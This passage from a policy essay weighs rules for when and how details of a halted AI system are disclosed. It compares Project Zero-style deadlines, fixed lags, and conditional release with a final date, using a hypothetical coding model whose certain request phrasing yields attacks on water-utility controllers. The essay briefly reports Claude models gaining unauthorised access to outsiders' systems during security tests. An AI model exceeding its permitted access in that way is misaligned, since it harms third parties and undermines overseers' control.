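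All of these rights depend on agreements with the companies. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator's right to say that a company has hidden something is worth less if the company can then end the evaluator's access, a threat that a law could remove.

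### A clock that follows the repair

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits before publishing, customarily for no more than 90 days. Under its 2025 policy, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, publishes the technical details 30 days after a fix if the maker releases one within 90 days. The delay gives users time to install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team normally publishes anyway, but it may wait up to 14 more days if a fix is imminent. The limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps victims uninformed.

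The deadline puts pressure on the maker, which could otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired as long as nobody else knew about it. About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero also publishes the maker's name, the product and the date the 90 days expire, but nothing about the flaw. Outsiders can then see whether everyone keeps to the schedule.

This model works when a repair ends most of the danger, so it is a poor fit for AI halts where the withheld information is a recipe for a pathogen, which no repair can make harmless. It also relies on a researcher who is independent of the maker and can publish against its wishes, but the developer or agency that halts an AI system may be the only one that knows why.

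### The choices a rule has to make

Customers notice when a public service stops, so there is little to gain from hiding the halt. A first notice could include the system's name, the general kind of danger and instructions for users. For a model that the public has never used, the notice could contain as little detail as Project Zero's, stating only that a developer has halted an unreleased system and that the record will open by a given date.

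The confidential report has to reach people who can act on it. A regulator can order further halts, other developers can repair models with the same weakness, and a legislative committee can question the regulator. The Fed's reports to Congress offer a precedent for including a senior member of the opposition. But every extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking, the chance that somebody does is about 2 percent with four recipients and 18 percent with 40. Rival developers can receive less information than the regulator, because they need to know about the weakness but not how capable the halted model was.

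The halt is a good point to start the clock because the developer's systems record when it happened, whereas an incident may be discovered much later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was found only after staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed. A clock that started on discovery would have started at least six months after that incident.

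The rule needs different disclosure dates for different kinds of information. Details of a weakness could come out 30 days after the last affected developer repairs its model. A description of the system's capabilities might follow after a year, when rivals will often have caught up.

The agency that ordered the halt should not decide whether to extend the secrecy, because the record may show that it made a mistake. A court or an independent panel could instead grant extensions of 90 days at a time, with written reasons, if disclosure would still do harm, which is the Bank of England's test. The record would have to be published by a fixed final date, even if that test was still met.

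Some material is never safe to publish. The Fed never has to publish the personal details of homeowners whose mortgages a bank has pledged, and a halt rule could permanently exclude a working attack or a pathogen recipe. The exclusion needs a narrow definition, and the published record should show what kind of material is missing, as METR's table does.

### One halt under three rules

Suppose a company switches off a coding model because a certain way of phrasing requests gets it to write a working attack on the controllers that water utilities use. Two rivals' models have the same weakness. After learning of it, one rival needs 30 days to repair its model and the other needs 120. The attack will keep working for years, because utilities replace their controllers slowly.

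Under immediate release, the company publishes everything on day 1. Under a fixed lag, it tells the regulator in confidence, and the regulator publishes the full record two years later. The third rule combines conditions with a final date. The company announces the halt and its general reason on day 1, and the regulator tells both rivals and the controllers' manufacturer in confidence. The regulator publishes the weakness 30 days after the last repair, or on day 365 at the latest, and never publishes the attack.

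| | Immediate release | Fixed lag | Conditions with a final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Everyone, including attackers, knows the weakness and the attack | The company and the regulator know the details. Customers know only that the service stopped | Everyone knows which system stopped and roughly why. The regulator, the rivals and the manufacturer know more |
| Day 90 | One rival has repaired its model, and attackers can exploit the other's | The rivals still do not know that their models are dangerous | One rival has finished its repair, and the other has 30 days to go. The public knows what it knew on day 1 |
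| Year 2 | The attack still works on old controllers | Everyone gets the full record, including the attack | The public has known the weakness since day 150. Only the confidential recipients have the attack |

Immediate release fails during the 120 days of repairs. Anyone can use the slower rival's model to write the attack, and many people will not need a model because the attack itself is public. The rule does let utilities take their controllers offline on day 1 and lets outsiders judge whether the halt was justified.

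The fixed lag is too long for the weakness, because rivals may run dangerous models for two years without being warned. It is also too short for the attack, because the regulator must then publish it while it still works. Telling the rivals in confidence would solve the first problem but not the second. Congress could choose a single lag for bank loans because borrowers' names mostly become less sensitive at a similar pace, whereas the parts of this record become less sensitive at different rates.

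The third rule can fail because a company controls when the condition is met. Suppose the slower rival fears losing customers when the weakness becomes public, and stretches its repair to 400 days. If the rule had no final date, this would delay publication until day 430. A final date of day 365 prevents that delay, but leaves the rival's model exposed for 35 days. The regulator can prevent that exposure by making the rival switch its model off before day 365, but only if the law lets it order a halt. The rule also depends on more people keeping a secret than the fixed lag does. If someone leaks the weakness in the first week, the effect is much like immediate release, except that the public may hear of it after the attackers.

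### When the keeper of the secret abuses it

In the same example, the regulator might have misread the tests and halted a model that could not have written a working attack. Under the fixed lag, the officials responsible could have changed jobs before anyone outside found out. Under the third rule, they would have a motive to tell the panel that the danger persisted. Officials could also use a secret order to help a competitor. Anyone who knew of an unannounced halt at a listed company could sell its shares before the price fell.

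The halted company is often the best check on the regulator, so a rule could guarantee its right to object to the order and to publish it with the hazardous details removed. Anthropic did this in June. That right doesn't help if the company also wants to keep the halt secret, for example because its own staff stole the model.

For those cases, the company and the regulator could deposit the full record with a court on day 1. The court would publish a hash of each part, which is a short code computed from the part's contents. Any change to the contents would change the code. The code reveals practically nothing about the contents, but anyone could use it years later to check that the released record was the one the court received. Because each part would have its own code, the court could keep the attack secret and people could still check the rest. The court would also release the record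 on the final date by default, so the regulator could not delay it by doing nothing. A yearly count of sealed records would let the public know that secret halts exist, which nobody could know about the Bank of England's loans.

A halt rule could borrow two further limits from existing rules. The 2009 US executive order on classified information forbids officials from classifying material to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. SB 53 forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks from their models. A halt rule with both limits would let a developer stay silent about a hazard, but would forbid it from falsely telling customers that it had switched off a model for routine maintenance.

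These bans work only if an insider is willing to report a breach. California's law protects whistleblowers. The final RAISE Act dropped such protections, along with a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

None of these measures would compensate a company that loses its customers in the first month of a mistaken halt. The company would need a judge who could read the sealed record within days and lift the order.
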